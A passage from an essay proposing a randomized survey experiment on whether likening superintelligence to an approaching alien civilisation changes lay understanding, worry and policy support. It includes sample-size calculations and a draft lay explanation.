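Anyone with a survey company's help could fill the gap. The test needs six steps:

1. **Write two versions.** Both define superintelligence in the same words and give the same reason for concern. Only one includes the aliens. The other uses the space for a plain restatement, so that the two are equally long.
2. **Put the comparison near the beginning.** When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved their metaphor to the end of the report, it no longer affected what people wanted to find out next. That is only one small experiment, but following it costs nothing.
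3. **Assign people at random.** A computer should choose who reads which version, so that the groups differ only by chance.
4. **Measure understanding, worry and policy support separately.** A question on understanding might ask whether a program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else is superintelligent, or whether companies could decide not to build such an AI. For policy, people should rate a ban, compulsory testing and legal liability one by one.
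5. **Ask again two weeks later.** An effect that lasts ten minutes is of little use to a teacher or a campaigner.
6. **Publish the plan first.** It should name the main measure and say how the researchers will score every answer, which would have prevented the argument about neighbourhood watch.

Separate measures matter because the comparison could, for example, make people more worried but no better at saying what superintelligence is. In that case a teacher should drop it, though a campaigner might be pleased with it. Asking people whether the comparison influenced them would not be a good test, because in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up to the first crime study, the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it.

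The plain version is hard to write. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that "problem" differs from "beast" in vividness and severity as well as in being literal, so a difference in how readers respond might have nothing to do with metaphor. Adding a third group that reads about a country of geniuses would show whether the alien comparison has any effect that another vivid comparison lacks. A bare definition isn't neutral either. Maas cites research suggesting that definitions of AI based on human-like performance, which policymakers prefer, may turn their attention towards future threats.

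The researchers should also keep everyone in the main analysis. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading quiz, which removed 38 of 200 from one group and 9 of 200 from another. If the alien comparison makes a text easier to follow, excluding people who fail the quiz would leave two groups that are no longer alike.

Most importantly, the test has to be large. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

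$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

- p₁ is the share of the plain group expected to give a certain answer, such as supporting a ban, and p₂ is the share expected in the alien group.
- z_α is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none.
- z_β is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, known as 80% power.

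Suppose half the plain group would support a ban, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. The first bracket is 2.8² = 7.84, and the second is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. Dividing their product by 0.05² gives about 1,560 people per group, or 3,120 for two groups. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 385 people per group, and detecting a rise to 52% would take about 9,800. If the researchers treat understanding, worry and policy support as equally important and want to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they need about 2,080 people per group instead of 1,560 to detect the rise to 55%.

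Small studies tend to miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 250 people per group, a true rise of five points has only about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and it does so only if chance pushes the measured rise to nearly nine points. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the first published figure is often too high. This may partly explain why the gap between beast and virus shrank from 18 points to somewhere between zero and eight.

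Paying 3,120 people the $1 each that Thibodeau and Boroditsky paid in their later experiments would cost $3,120 before fees. Paying them the $16.50 each that Hou and colleagues paid for a much longer session would cost over $51,000.

A speaker with no budget can catch the worst misunderstandings by asking ten people to explain the idea back to her. If a quarter of listeners form a particular false belief, the chance that at least one of the ten will have it is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. Their explanations can reveal a sentence that needs rewriting, but ten people are far too few to show whether the comparison persuades anyone.

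### A sample explanation

This draft is for adults who have used a chatbot and know nothing else about the subject:

> Superintelligence means AI that does better than any human at nearly all the work people do by thinking, such as research, planning and persuasion. Nobody has shown that they have built one, and experts disagree about when anyone will. If you heard that a civilisation cleverer than ours was on its way to Earth, you would probably want people to start preparing, even if you didn't know when it would arrive or what it wanted. Superintelligence is worrying for a similar reason, because we might not be able to stop it if it wanted something that was bad for us. But unlike with aliens, people are building AI, so they can test it, change it or decide not to build it. AI also learns from what people have written, so it may understand us very well, and it could make a million copies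 of itself, which no alien visitor could do. And nobody has met aliens, so we can't judge how likely a disaster is by imagining them.

The first paragraph uses a definition close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. The second doesn't mention invasion. It also gives no date, because Russell's 30 to 50 years would add a forecast to the story. Its last two sentences contain the argument, so they belong in the plain version of the test too. Otherwise the experiment would compare an argument with no argument, and any effect of the argument would be attributed to the alien comparison.

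A busy editor would cut the third paragraph first, and listeners may remember the approaching civilisation long after they have forgotten that paragraph's corrections. To test whether the corrections help, another group in the experiment could read the draft without them. If, two weeks later, this group is just as likely as those who read the full draft to know that people can still decide not to build superintelligence, the corrections do no good where they are. The speaker should then try putting them inside the story, by having companies on Earth build the visitors.
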